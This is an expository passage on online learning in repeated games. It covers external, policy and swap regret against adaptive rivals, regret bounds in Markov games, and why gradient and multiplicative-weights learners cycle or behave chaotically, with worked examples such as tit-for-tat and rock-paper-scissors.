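OPT is at most $hT$, so setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ keeps the expected regret below $2h\sqrt{T\ln k}$. This bound grows with the square root of $T$, so the bound on regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

In matching pennies, payoffs run from −1 to 1, so $h$ is 2. The regret bound is then about 0.33 a round over 100 rounds and 0.033 a round over 10,000. Suppose a rival writes down 10,000 moves in advance, 7,000 of them heads, in any order. Always playing heads would earn 0.4 a round, so multiplicative weights earns at least 0.36 a round on average.

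Often the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, which is called *bandit feedback*. The Exp3 algorithm estimates every action's payoff by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of having chosen that action and recording zero for the others. These estimates are correct on average. Hartline gives a regret bound of about $2.63h\sqrt{Tk\ln k}$, which is larger than the bound with full feedback, but regret per round still approaches zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

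When the learner's behavior does not affect the payoff each action offers, as in betting on the weather, external regret is the extra amount the learner would have earned by always playing the single best action. If the learner draws its action afresh each round, the same regret bound also holds against a rival that reacts to its past moves, but the regret no longer measures what the learner would have earned by behaving differently.

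### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. The payoffs are the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 given earlier. A learner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

We compute external regret by holding tit-for-tat's actual moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating against those moves would have earned 3. Defecting was the best fixed action, so the external regret is zero. But if the learner had actually cooperated in every round, tit-for-tat would have done the same, and the learner would have earned 300.

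| Learner's policy | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

External regret ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The cooperator has a regret of 200 because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, but tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector. Multiplicative weights has the same problem, since it shifts towards defection after every round because defection is the best response to either move.

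*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) made this problem explicit. External regret compares the learner's loss with that of a different sequence of actions, but assumes the rival still reacts to the actions the learner actually played. An algorithm can even reduce its regret by making the alternatives worse, in which case it is, in the paper's words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". If some action provokes the rival into imposing the maximum loss on every action in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no regret.

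They proposed *policy regret*, which lets the rival react to the alternative too. If the payoff in round $t$ can depend on all the learner's actions so far, it is

$$P_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

This version of policy regret equals external regret if the rival does not react. It still compares the learner only with constant actions, so it does not account for the 302 that the learner could earn against tit-for-tat by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last.

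### Why no algorithm can keep policy regret low

Arora and colleagues proved that every algorithm has policy regret that grows in proportion to $T$ against some rival. The proof uses a rival that punishes the learner's first move for ever:

1. Before play starts, the learner's algorithm gives some probability to each possible first action. Let $y$ be an action with probability $p>0$.
2. The rival makes every action pay 0 from the second round on if the learner's first action was $y$, and 1 if it was anything else.
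3. The learner starts with $y$ with probability $p$, and then loses a payoff of 1 in each of the remaining $T-1$ rounds. Its expected loss is $p(T-1)$.
4. Always playing some other action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$.

The external regret is zero because all actions have the same payoff after the first round. With two actions, the rival can choose $y$ so that $p$ is at least one half. Even without knowing the algorithm, the rival can pick $y$ at random from $k$ actions, and the learner will play $y$ with probability $1/k$.

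The learner in this proof makes one mistake that it could not have foreseen and can never undo. The same can happen against real strategies. *Grim trigger*, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. A learner that defects even once to see what happens permanently loses its rival's cooperation.

Arora and colleagues also describe a rival designed against Exp3. The rival simulates the algorithm and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. Any action that Exp3 comes to prefer therefore brings a larger loss, which pushes Exp3's probabilities towards equality, so with $k$ actions it loses about $1/k$ a round. A player that stuck to one action would do far better, because the simulated Exp3 would move away from that action and the action's loss would shrink.

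### Holding each action for a block of rounds

Low policy regret becomes possible if the rival forgets. Arora and colleagues call a rival *m-memory-bounded* if the payoff in each round depends only on the learner's current action and its $m$ previous ones. Tit-for-tat has $m=1$. Their repair wraps a standard no-regret algorithm in a loop:

1. Ask the algorithm for an action.
2. Play that action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$.
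3. Report the average payoff of the block to the algorithm as if it came from a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the rival remembers only the current action, so the payoffs match those from always playing that action. With blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a block of cooperation averages 3 after a cooperative block and 2.7 after a defecting one. A block of defection averages 1.4 after a cooperative block and 1 after a defecting one. Cooperation now looks better in both cases, so the algorithm that previously learned to defect learns to cooperate. Even blocks of three rounds are long enough for this.

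If the original algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the new policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

The original algorithm now makes only $T/\tau$ decisions, each lasting $\tau$ rounds, which gives the first term, $\tau R(T/\tau)$. The middle term accounts for the $m$ rounds at the start of each block when the rival still remembers the old action, and the last $\tau$ accounts for an incomplete final block. When $R(J)$ grows with $\sqrt J$, longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the middle one. The best block length is of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

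For Exp3, the main term of the bound is $(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With two actions and a one-round memory, it permits a loss of 92 out of a possible 100 in the first 100 rounds, and about 4% of the maximum after a million rounds. The guarantee is therefore not very informative for short encounters, even though blocks work well against tit-for-tat in practice. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) recounts a 2014 proof by Dekel and colleagues that no algorithm can improve on the order $T^{2/3}$ under bandit feedback.

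### When the rival is learning too

The same 2018 paper shows that the two kinds of regret can conflict. Suppose that when a learner's previous two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching, and when they differed, it earns 0. Sticking to one action is the best long-run policy and earns 1/2 a round. But switching would have earned 1 in each round, so the external regret grows by about 1/2 a round. Any learner that keeps its external regret low in this game must earn very little.

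Arora and colleagues reply that a self-interested rival would have no reason to set such payoffs. They prove that the conflict disappears if both players use *stable* no-regret algorithms, whose choices change little when the other player's last $m$ moves change. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 both qualify. Such a rival would be playing almost the same policy now even if the learner had acted differently for a few rounds, so including its reaction changes the comparison little. The policy regret exceeds the external regret by at most a term of order $m\sqrt T$.

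In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a rival running multiplicative weights comes to defect whatever the learner does. Defecting is then the right reply, and both regrets are low, though each player earns about 1 per round. The theorem does not cover tit-for-tat, which reacts completely to a single move. The theorem's version of policy regret also changes only the learner's last $m$ moves, so it misses influence that builds up over a long time. A rival can use that influence to profit from a no-regret learner, as a later section shows.

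If all players are no-regret learners, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. The definition uses a hypothetical mediator who draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and tells each player its own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action. If the mediator picks a past round at random and recommends what the players did in it, no player would gain from a fixed action exactly when no player has external regret.

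This result is useful in a two-player zero-sum game because every coarse correlated equilibrium gives both players their Nash equilibrium payoffs. In other games it can allow very poor play. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie costs both players 6. In one coarse correlated equilibrium, one player, chosen at random, shows scissors and the other shows paper. Each player averages zero, and no fixed action would do better. But a player told to show paper knows that the other will show scissors, and still shows paper even though rock would win.

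*Swap regret* detects this mistake. It asks how much more the learner would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another of its choice, for instance by playing rock every time it played paper:

$$\max_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(f(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\right]$$

Here $f$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the example, replacing paper with rock turns a loss into a win in half the rounds, so the swap regret is 1 a round although the external regret is zero. Hartline builds an algorithm with low swap regret from $k$ ordinary no-regret learners, one for each action. If all players use such algorithms, average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player does best to follow the mediator's recommendation even after hearing it.

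However, swap regret still holds the rival's moves fixed, so always defecting against tit-for-tat has zero swap regret too. Arora and colleagues show that low policy regret leads to a larger set of outcomes, the *policy equilibria*, which contains every coarse correlated equilibrium and others. All these results concern average play, and the players' actual choices can cycle forever and sometimes become chaotic.

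### Comparing the learner with strategies that react

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object to both of the assumptions that made low policy regret possible. The 2018 theorem requires rivals that barely respond to recent play, which excludes many of the interesting ones. The limit of $m$ rounds on how long the learner's actions can affect a rival is also stricter than it looks, because a rival that remembers only the last round can still punish a defection for ever. Under grim trigger, the rival cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects, so after the learner defects once, the rival's own defections keep the punishment going.

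Their alternative, *repeated policy regret*, compares the learner with strategies that can themselves react to the history of play, while the rivals go on reacting too. Let $G_T(\pi,\sigma)$ be the learner's expected total when it uses the sequence of strategies $\pi$ and the rivals use $\sigma$. The measure, written here with payoffs instead of losses, is

$$\max_{\hat\pi\in\mathcal C}G_T(\hat\pi,\sigma)-G_T(\pi,\sigma)$$

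where $\mathcal C$ is the set of strategies allowed in the comparison. Two tit-for-tat players have vanishing repeated policy regret per round and earn 3 a round each. Their external regret grows in proportion to $T$, because each could have earned 5 against the other's fixed record of cooperation.

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep this regret low without restrictions. The comparison strategy must not change too much over time, or it could contain the perfect reply to every round in advance. Both the comparison strategy and the rivals must also have imperfect memory, or endless punishment becomes possible again. Liu and colleagues assume that memory fades exponentially. If two histories agree in the last $L$ rounds, the ratio of the probabilities of any action after them must lie between $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ and $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some $\gamma$ below 1.

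Exact tit-for-tat breaks this condition, because a single defection cuts its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. How much it would have to be softened to meet the condition depends on the algorithm. The simplest of their three algorithms minimises a weaker regret, in which the learner deviates in only one round at a time. For two players, its theorem requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8. A softened, symmetric tit-for-tat within this limit would cooperate at most 53% of the time after the learner cooperates and at least 47% of the time after the learner defects, so it would barely react to the learner's last move.

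Another algorithm minimises the full measure and covers more realistic rivals. It requires the rival to have a fixed memory length, change strategy slowly, and play every action with at least some minimum probability. A rival that follows tit-for-tat but picks at random one time in ten would qualify. The remaining algorithm relies on a subroutine that solves hard optimisation problems and may take too long to run. In experiments, minimising these measures led to more cooperation and higher rewards in games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters get the large prize only if both go after it.

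### Limits in games with states

The results so far concern games in which every round offers the same choices. In a stochastic game, the learner's actions also affect which state comes next, and even low external regret can become unattainable. Suppose play consists of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner that sees states and payoffs but not the rival's actions. They prove that its regret against the best fixed policy can be at least of order

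$$\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},\,K\}$$

The proof builds a game like a combination lock. The learner has two actions at each step and gets a high reward at the end only if all its choices were right. The right policy never changes, but the rival scrambles the states along the way, so the learner cannot tell until the end whether its earlier choices were right. With $H$ steps, it is in effect trying $2^H$ combinations one by one, which is more than a billion when $H = 30$.

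Even when the learner sees the rival's actions, its regret can still be exponential in $H$. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove this in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* for a rival that picks at random among just $H$ simple policies in each episode. If the rival reveals its whole policy after each episode, the learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$, provided it is compared only with policies that depend on the current state.

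Allowing policies that remember the whole episode can make the comparison unreasonable. If a rival chooses all its moves at random and a learner earns 1 for matching the last one, no learner can average more than one half. But a policy chosen afterwards can use the first $H-1$ moves to identify each past episode and match its last move, so every learner has large regret unless there are exponentially many episodes. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, Liu and colleagues also show that finding good policies can take impractically long even when the learner knows the game and the rival reveals everything.

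*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) considers policy regret against a rival that forgets all past episodes and responds to the learner's current policy by one fixed rule. The learner can still need to try every policy it has, because the rival's responses to two nearly identical policies may be unrelated. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies. Seeing the rival's policy after each episode does not help, because it does not show how the rival would have responded to a different learner policy.

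Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the rival is *consistent*, meaning that if two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the rival acts the same way there against both. This assumption makes policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes possible. They argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested rival. But a rival that plans ahead will often break it, because its best move in one state can depend on what the learner will do in later ones.

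Tian and colleagues obtain regret of order $K^{2/3}$ against a less demanding benchmark, the game's Nash value, which is the average payoff the learner could secure against any opponent. A learner can meet this benchmark without exploiting any of the rival's mistakes.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) introduced *empirical Nash-value regret*, which sets a higher target than the Nash value. The target is the value of a game in which the rival may choose, in each state, only among the policies it actually used there. If the rival never changes its policy, the measure equals external regret. In matching pennies, if the rival's probability of showing heads varies between 60% and 70%, the target is 0.2 a round, compared with a Nash value of zero.

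However, a rival can lower this target to zero for the whole match by playing heads with 30% probability in just one round, because the set of policies it has used then includes biases in both directions. The measure also does not reward cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector faces both cooperation and defection, so the target is 1 a round, and the defector already earns slightly more than that.

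The learner does not need to know in advance how much the rival's policies will vary. The February algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt K$ against a fixed rival and rises to at most order $K^{2/3}$ as the rival's policies vary more. Stale estimates are again the difficulty in the worst case. Suppose the loss in a state is 0 for 990,000 episodes and then 1 in each of the next 10,000. At the end, a running average of the loss is only 0.01. A learner that relies on this average to choose actions earlier in each episode would estimate the total loss over those last 10,000 episodes at about 50 instead of 10,000. Forgetting old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

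In November, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave an algorithm that removes this penalty, with regret of order $\sqrt K$ against any rival, even one that sees the learner's policy before choosing its own for the episode. The algorithm keeps many candidate tables of future losses and checks them against the total loss of whole episodes, so an outdated estimate for one state cannot distort its choices for long. It is not yet practical to run, because with ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, the number of candidate tables could reach about $10^{40}$.

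## Why learners that adapt to each other cycle or become chaotic

Regret guarantees apply to averages, and an average can converge while the players' actual choices keep changing. This happens even in games small enough to work out by hand.

### Two learners and one product

Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to minimize the product $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither player can change the product alone. Matching pennies is the same game with both numbers limited to between −1 and 1. If the learner shows heads with probability $p$ and the rival with probability $q$, the learner's average payoff is the product $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

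Let both players learn by gradient steps, the usual way to train neural networks. Each repeatedly moves its own number a little in the direction that improves its own result. With step size $\eta$, this gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t$$

If play starts at $x=1$ and $y=0$, the second player raises $y$ because $x$ is positive. A positive $y$ makes the first player lower $x$. When $x$ drops below zero, the second player starts to lower $y$, and so on. Each player responds to where the other is now, so the pair circles the equilibrium. If we square both updates and add them, the cross terms cancel:

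$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or 1.64 after 100 steps. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that infinitely small steps would remove this growth but not the circling. The quantity $\frac12(x^2+y^2)$ would then stay constant, like the energy of a pendulum without friction.

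This problem occurs in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, built a tiny GAN whose generator only had to learn the mean of a distribution. Under gradient training, the generator circled the true mean without reaching it. Common fixes, such as momentum or extra training for the second network, narrowed the cycle but did not remove it.

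### Why opposed objectives produce rotation

A matrix of derivatives shows where the circling comes from. Give each player a loss to minimise, $\ell_1=xy$ and $\ell_2=-xy$. The slope of each loss in its owner's variable is $y$ for the first player and $-x$ for the second. The matrix $J$ records how these two slopes change with $x$ and $y$:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every square matrix $J$ is the sum of a symmetric part $S=\frac12(J+J^{\mathsf T})$, whose entries match across the diagonal, and an antisymmetric part $A=\frac12(J-J^{\mathsf T})$, whose entries have opposite signs across it. In this game $S$ is zero, so the players always move at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium and never approach it.

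If the players share a loss $f$, the off-diagonal entries of $J$ are $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$ and $\partial^2 f/\partial y\,\partial x$. These are equal, so $A$ is zero. Both players descend $f$, and each small step lowers it, so they cannot return to a point they have left. Letcher and colleagues call games with $A=0$ *potential games* and games with $S=0$ *Hamiltonian games*.

Most games contain some of each. Suppose the two players in the opening example compete over $xy+0.05x^2-0.05y^2$, which penalises each for extreme choices. The game is still zero-sum, but $J$ now has 0.1 in both diagonal entries, and with a step size of 0.1 their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 0.995 a step. The rotation produced by opposed objectives therefore does not always prevent convergence, but it does restrict the step size. Here the players move outwards again at any step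 size above about 0.2, whereas without the $xy$ term they would still converge with step sizes of almost 20.

The split has a technical weakness. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) argues that $J$ depends on the coordinates used to describe the strategies, and that not every game can be divided into a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game. It offers a different decomposition that works for games with finitely many actions.

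### Shapley's counterexample

Game theorists once hoped that learning would explain why people play Nash equilibria. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play never reaches the only equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) retells the result and describes how it changed the field.

One version of Shapley's game is rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1 and a loss or a tie pays 0. At the equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose the learner has been playing rock and the rival paper. The learner eventually switches to scissors, and the rival responds with rock. The learner then switches to paper, the rival to scissors, the learner back to rock, and the rival back to paper. The cycle has six steps and no ties.

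In fictitious play, players respond to the whole record of past moves, so each run of identical rounds has to outweigh everything before it. Each run is about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, which makes every full cycle about ten times as long as the last, so the overall frequencies of the players' moves never settle. They do settle in two-player zero-sum games, and *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that convergence proofs for learning methods mostly cover such special classes.

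Players sometimes earn more when they fail to converge. Every round of the cycle has a winner, so the two players earn an average of 1/2 each. At the equilibrium, a third of the rounds are ties, which lowers the average to 1/3. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a similar result for a three-player game, in which players can earn far more in the cycle than at the equilibrium.

In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), groups of people also fell into stable cycles when they played a version of rock-paper-scissors with more choices, which rewarded thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Some economists had argued that such reasoning would lead players to equilibrium.

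### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

An observer who recognises a cycle can predict what comes next. In a *chaotic* system, the motion stays within bounds, but tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails even though nothing is random. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that the players' learning can be chaotic in rock-paper-scissors.

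Their players follow the *replicator equations*, which describe multiplicative weights when the steps are very small. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the learner chooses action $i$, let $y$ be the rival's probabilities and let $A$ now be the table of the learner's payoffs. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\left[(Ay)_i-x\cdot Ay\right]$$

Here $(Ay)_i$ is the average payoff of action $i$ against the rival's current mix, and $x\cdot Ay$ is the learner's average payoff overall. Actions that do better than average become more likely, at a rate proportional to how likely they already are. The rival follows the same kind of equation with its own payoffs.

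Sato and colleagues changed one rule of the game so that a tie gives the learner $\theta$ and the rival $-\theta$. The game remains zero-sum, and in equilibrium both players still choose each action with probability one third.

The product of all six probabilities, $x_1x_2x_3y_1y_2y_3$, never changes. If $g$ is the learner's current average payoff, the percentage growth rates of the learner's three probabilities add up to $\theta-3g$ and the rival's add up to $3g-\theta$, so the product's growth rate, which is the sum of all six, is zero. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/729, so players who start anywhere else have a smaller product and can never reach the equilibrium.

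When ties pay zero, simulated play follows regular, almost repeating paths. With other tie payoffs, some starting points lead to chaos. The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ measures this: a tiny gap between two starts grows on average like $e^{\lambda t}$. The rival in these runs starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and the largest exponents are:

| Learner's starting mix (rock, paper, scissors) | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=0.25$ | $\theta=0.5$ |
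|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 1%, 49% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 50%, 2%, 48% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 50%, 3%, 47% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 50%, 4%, 46% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 50%, 5%, 45% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The values of 0.001 are numerical error, because the true exponent is zero when ties have a payoff of zero. At the largest exponent, small errors double in about 11 time units, or roughly 1,100 rounds of multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01. Knowing the starting mix a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 112 time units. Starting points that lead to regular motion also lie so close to those that lead to chaos that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given point is.

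The learner's long-run average payoff is still predictable. Since the product of the probabilities is fixed, none of them can drift towards zero, so $\theta-3g$ must average zero over time. The average payoff is therefore $\theta/3$, the same as at the equilibrium. The payoff varies more from moment to moment than it would at the equilibrium, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

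If the two players' tie payoffs add up to less than zero, the players approach a cycle in which each plays almost only rock, then almost only paper, then almost only scissors, for longer and longer stretches. If the payoffs add up to more than zero, the same happens, but the lengths of the stretches become irregular.

Sato and colleagues suggest that chaos may even protect a learner, because an opponent cannot extrapolate and exploit a chaotic path for long, as it could a regular one. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos.

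### How common chaos is

Rock-paper-scissors could be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with many moves and fixed payoffs. Their players used *experience-weighted attraction*, a rule that matches fairly well how people learn simple games. In its noise-free form, each action has a score $Q_i$, and $u_i$ is the action's average payoff against the others' current mixes:

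$$Q_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q_i+u_i,\qquad x_i\propto e^{\beta Q_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting and $\beta$ is how strongly the player favours high scores. Without forgetting, the rule is multiplicative weights.

In Galla and Farmer's study, players who forgot quickly tended to converge to a single point. Players with long memories had a huge number of possible resting points when their payoffs were aligned, and often cycled or became chaotic when their payoffs were opposed.

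Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) report in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that learners in two-player zero-sum games converge if they forget the past, however slowly. Chaos occurs across a wider range of learning parameters as the players' payoffs go from exactly opposed to unrelated.

It also grows with the number of players. For $p$ players with unrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculate that learning settles at a single point only if

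$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where they have rescaled $\beta$ to allow for the number of actions. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. In larger groups, players therefore have to forget faster or react less strongly. In one three-player game with partly opposed payoffs, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.038 to 0.037 turned a cycle into chaos. At 0.01, the probability of choosing a given action could vary over time by a factor of up to $10^{20}$.

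The evidence for large groups is mostly theoretical. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so the simulations stopped at five players with four actions each, where the predicted boundary matched the results only roughly. Sanders and colleagues also counted a run as chaotic if it had not settled within 500,000 steps, although some runs that look chaotic eventually reach a fixed point. They studied games with random payoffs, but payoffs in real settings such as traffic or auctions have structure that may make learning more or less stable.

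Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested whether the choice of learning rule explains these results. They searched random payoff tables for cycles of best replies like the one in Shapley's game. The presence of these cycles predicted when six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge, and the cycles dominated in complicated, competitive games.

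Larger steps make matters worse. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that multiplicative weights with ordinary, finite steps is chaotic in zero-sum games, and *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extends the result to wider families of games. However, both proofs use a weak definition of chaos. They track each action's accumulated payoff, which can grow without limit, and require only that nearby starting points separate exponentially. The steady outward spiral in the $xy$ example would also meet this definition, even though it is predictable.

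### Instability without opposed goals

Learners can become unstable even when they have no reason to work against each other. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, consider a large population of drivers who choose between two identical roads each day. If a fraction $x$ takes a road, the cost of using it is $x^p$. An even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome for everybody. Under multiplicative weights, the fraction on the first road changes from one day to the next by

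$$x\leftarrow\frac{x\,e^{-ax^p}}{x\,e^{-ax^p}+(1-x)\,e^{-a(1-x)^p}}$$

where $a$ measures how strongly drivers react to a difference in cost. Close to an even split, this rule multiplies any imbalance by $1-ap/2^p$ each day. The imbalance dies out if $a$ is below $2^{p+1}/p$. Above that, drivers overreact to yesterday's jam, and the imbalance changes sides and grows.

When $p=1$, the limit is $a=4$. At $a=8$, traffic ends up in a two-day cycle, with 98% of drivers on one road one day and 98% on the other the next. The average travel time is then 1.9 times that of an even split. As $a$ grows, this ratio approaches $2^p$, which is 16 when $p=4$.

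This is a potential game, so the drivers all move downhill on the same function. The instability comes from steps so large that they overshoot the bottom, not from rotation. With identical roads, the drivers settle into a regular two-day cycle. Piliouras and colleagues also show chaos on two roads with different costs, using ordinary gradient steps. The problem can persist when drivers differ. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example where half the population learns three times as fast as the other half. The system converges at low learning rates and becomes unstable or chaotic as the rates rise.

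Learners can achieve low regret and still behave chaotically. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with six players who have two actions each, made from a chaotic three-player system and an exact copy of it. Under the replicator equations, the players' policies move chaotically the whole time, yet every player's average swap regret falls in proportion to $1/T$, the best possible rate, and their average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

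This chaos requires each player to start with exactly the same policy as its copy, which would never happen by chance. In simulations, a tiny difference between a player and its copy grows until the system leaves the chaotic region and settles into one of several cycles. Which cycle it reaches depends on the exact difference, so the outcome is still hard to predict.

### A barrier to stable learning

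In some games, no learning algorithm of the usual kind can be stable, so looking for a better one will not always help. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning process with a few natural properties reaches Nash equilibria in every game. Their proof used a specially constructed game whose equilibria form a loop.

In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (November 2026), Soleymani, Farina and colleagues found a similar barrier in a much simpler kind of game. Two players each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the game is zero-sum, with a payoff that is a quadratic function of those numbers. Its *first-order* equilibria, where the slope of the payoff shows neither player a way to improve by a small change, consist of one isolated point and a closed loop of six line segments.

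Suppose a learning method is continuous and deterministic, leaves every equilibrium unchanged, and brings all starting points close to the set of equilibria within some fixed number of steps. If the equilibria form a loop and a separate point, running the method for that many steps would squeeze the solid box of starting points into the neighbourhood of the loop and the point while keeping every point of the loop in place. This is impossible without tearing the box, which a continuous method can't do, just as you can't shrink a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it if the rim is held still.

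The theorem covers gradient steps, momentum and methods with a finite memory, and it still holds if the payoffs change slightly. It does not apply to methods that use randomness, make sudden jumps or aim for one particular equilibrium instead of the whole set. It also does not show that learners in this game cycle or become chaotic.

### Predicting cycles and averages

Two other papers from 2026 are about what we can still predict when learning does not converge. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a fast test of whether a proposed cycle is stable, meaning that learners that start near it will keep following it. Fictitious play and the replicator equations have the same stable cycles.

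In some games, the test works without the exact payoffs. Suppose each combination of actions is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if a single player could make that move without lowering their own payoff. If some points form a cycle with no arrows leading out, the cycle is stable whatever the size of the payoff differences. The six-step cycle in Shapley's game is an example. But the test only checks a cycle that somebody has already proposed, and finding all the stable cycles of a large game may be hard.

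*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) predicts the long-run averages of chaotic learning instead of individual moves. It studies two-road traffic games in which drivers learn by multiplicative weights. A histogram of one road's daily share of traffic, recorded over a long time, often approaches the same shape from almost any starting point within a range. That shape then gives the long-run average of any quantity that depends continuously on the traffic, such as cost or regret.

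In these games the average share of traffic equals the equilibrium share, but if the cost curves upwards, its average is usually higher than at equilibrium and never lower. For some parameters the starting point can still matter in the long run, because different starts can lead to different histograms, or some to chaos and others to a regular cycle. The results also depend on the traffic being a single number, and nobody has a comparable account of chaos among many learners with many actions.

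### What the repairs cost

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of no-regret learners' policies approaches an equilibrium even while the policies circle it. A player can therefore learn first and use the average afterwards, but this helps only if the players' behavior during learning doesn't matter much. In the two-day traffic cycle, the average split is perfect, but drivers' trips still take nearly twice as long. Outside zero-sum games, the average may not converge, as in Shapley's game, or may only reach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

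Averaging is also poorly suited to neural networks. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee requires each player's loss to be convex in its own parameters, a condition neural networks don't meet. Averaging the weights of two good networks may produce one that performs badly.

**Optimistic updates.** An *optimistic* learner assumes that its slope will go on changing as it just did. In the opening example, the updates become

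$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta y_t+\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+2\eta x_t-\eta x_{t-1}$$

Each player now responds to where the other is heading, and the spiral turns inwards. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the centre shrinks by about 0.5% a step, falling to about 60% of its initial value after 100 steps. Daskalakis and colleagues proved convergence for games of this form, and their experiments showed that optimistic training also improved GANs that generated images and DNA sequences. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that the convergence is exponentially fast.

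Optimism works only if both players use it. If one player is optimistic and the other takes plain gradient steps, they circle the equilibrium at a distance that grows by only about half a percent in 100 steps. A learner also has to know what kind of game it is in. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* proves that the effects of the two kinds of update reverse in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff. In these games, nearby starting points spread apart exponentially under optimistic updates and draw together under plain ones. Optimistic methods also face the topological barrier, because they are just methods with a short memory.

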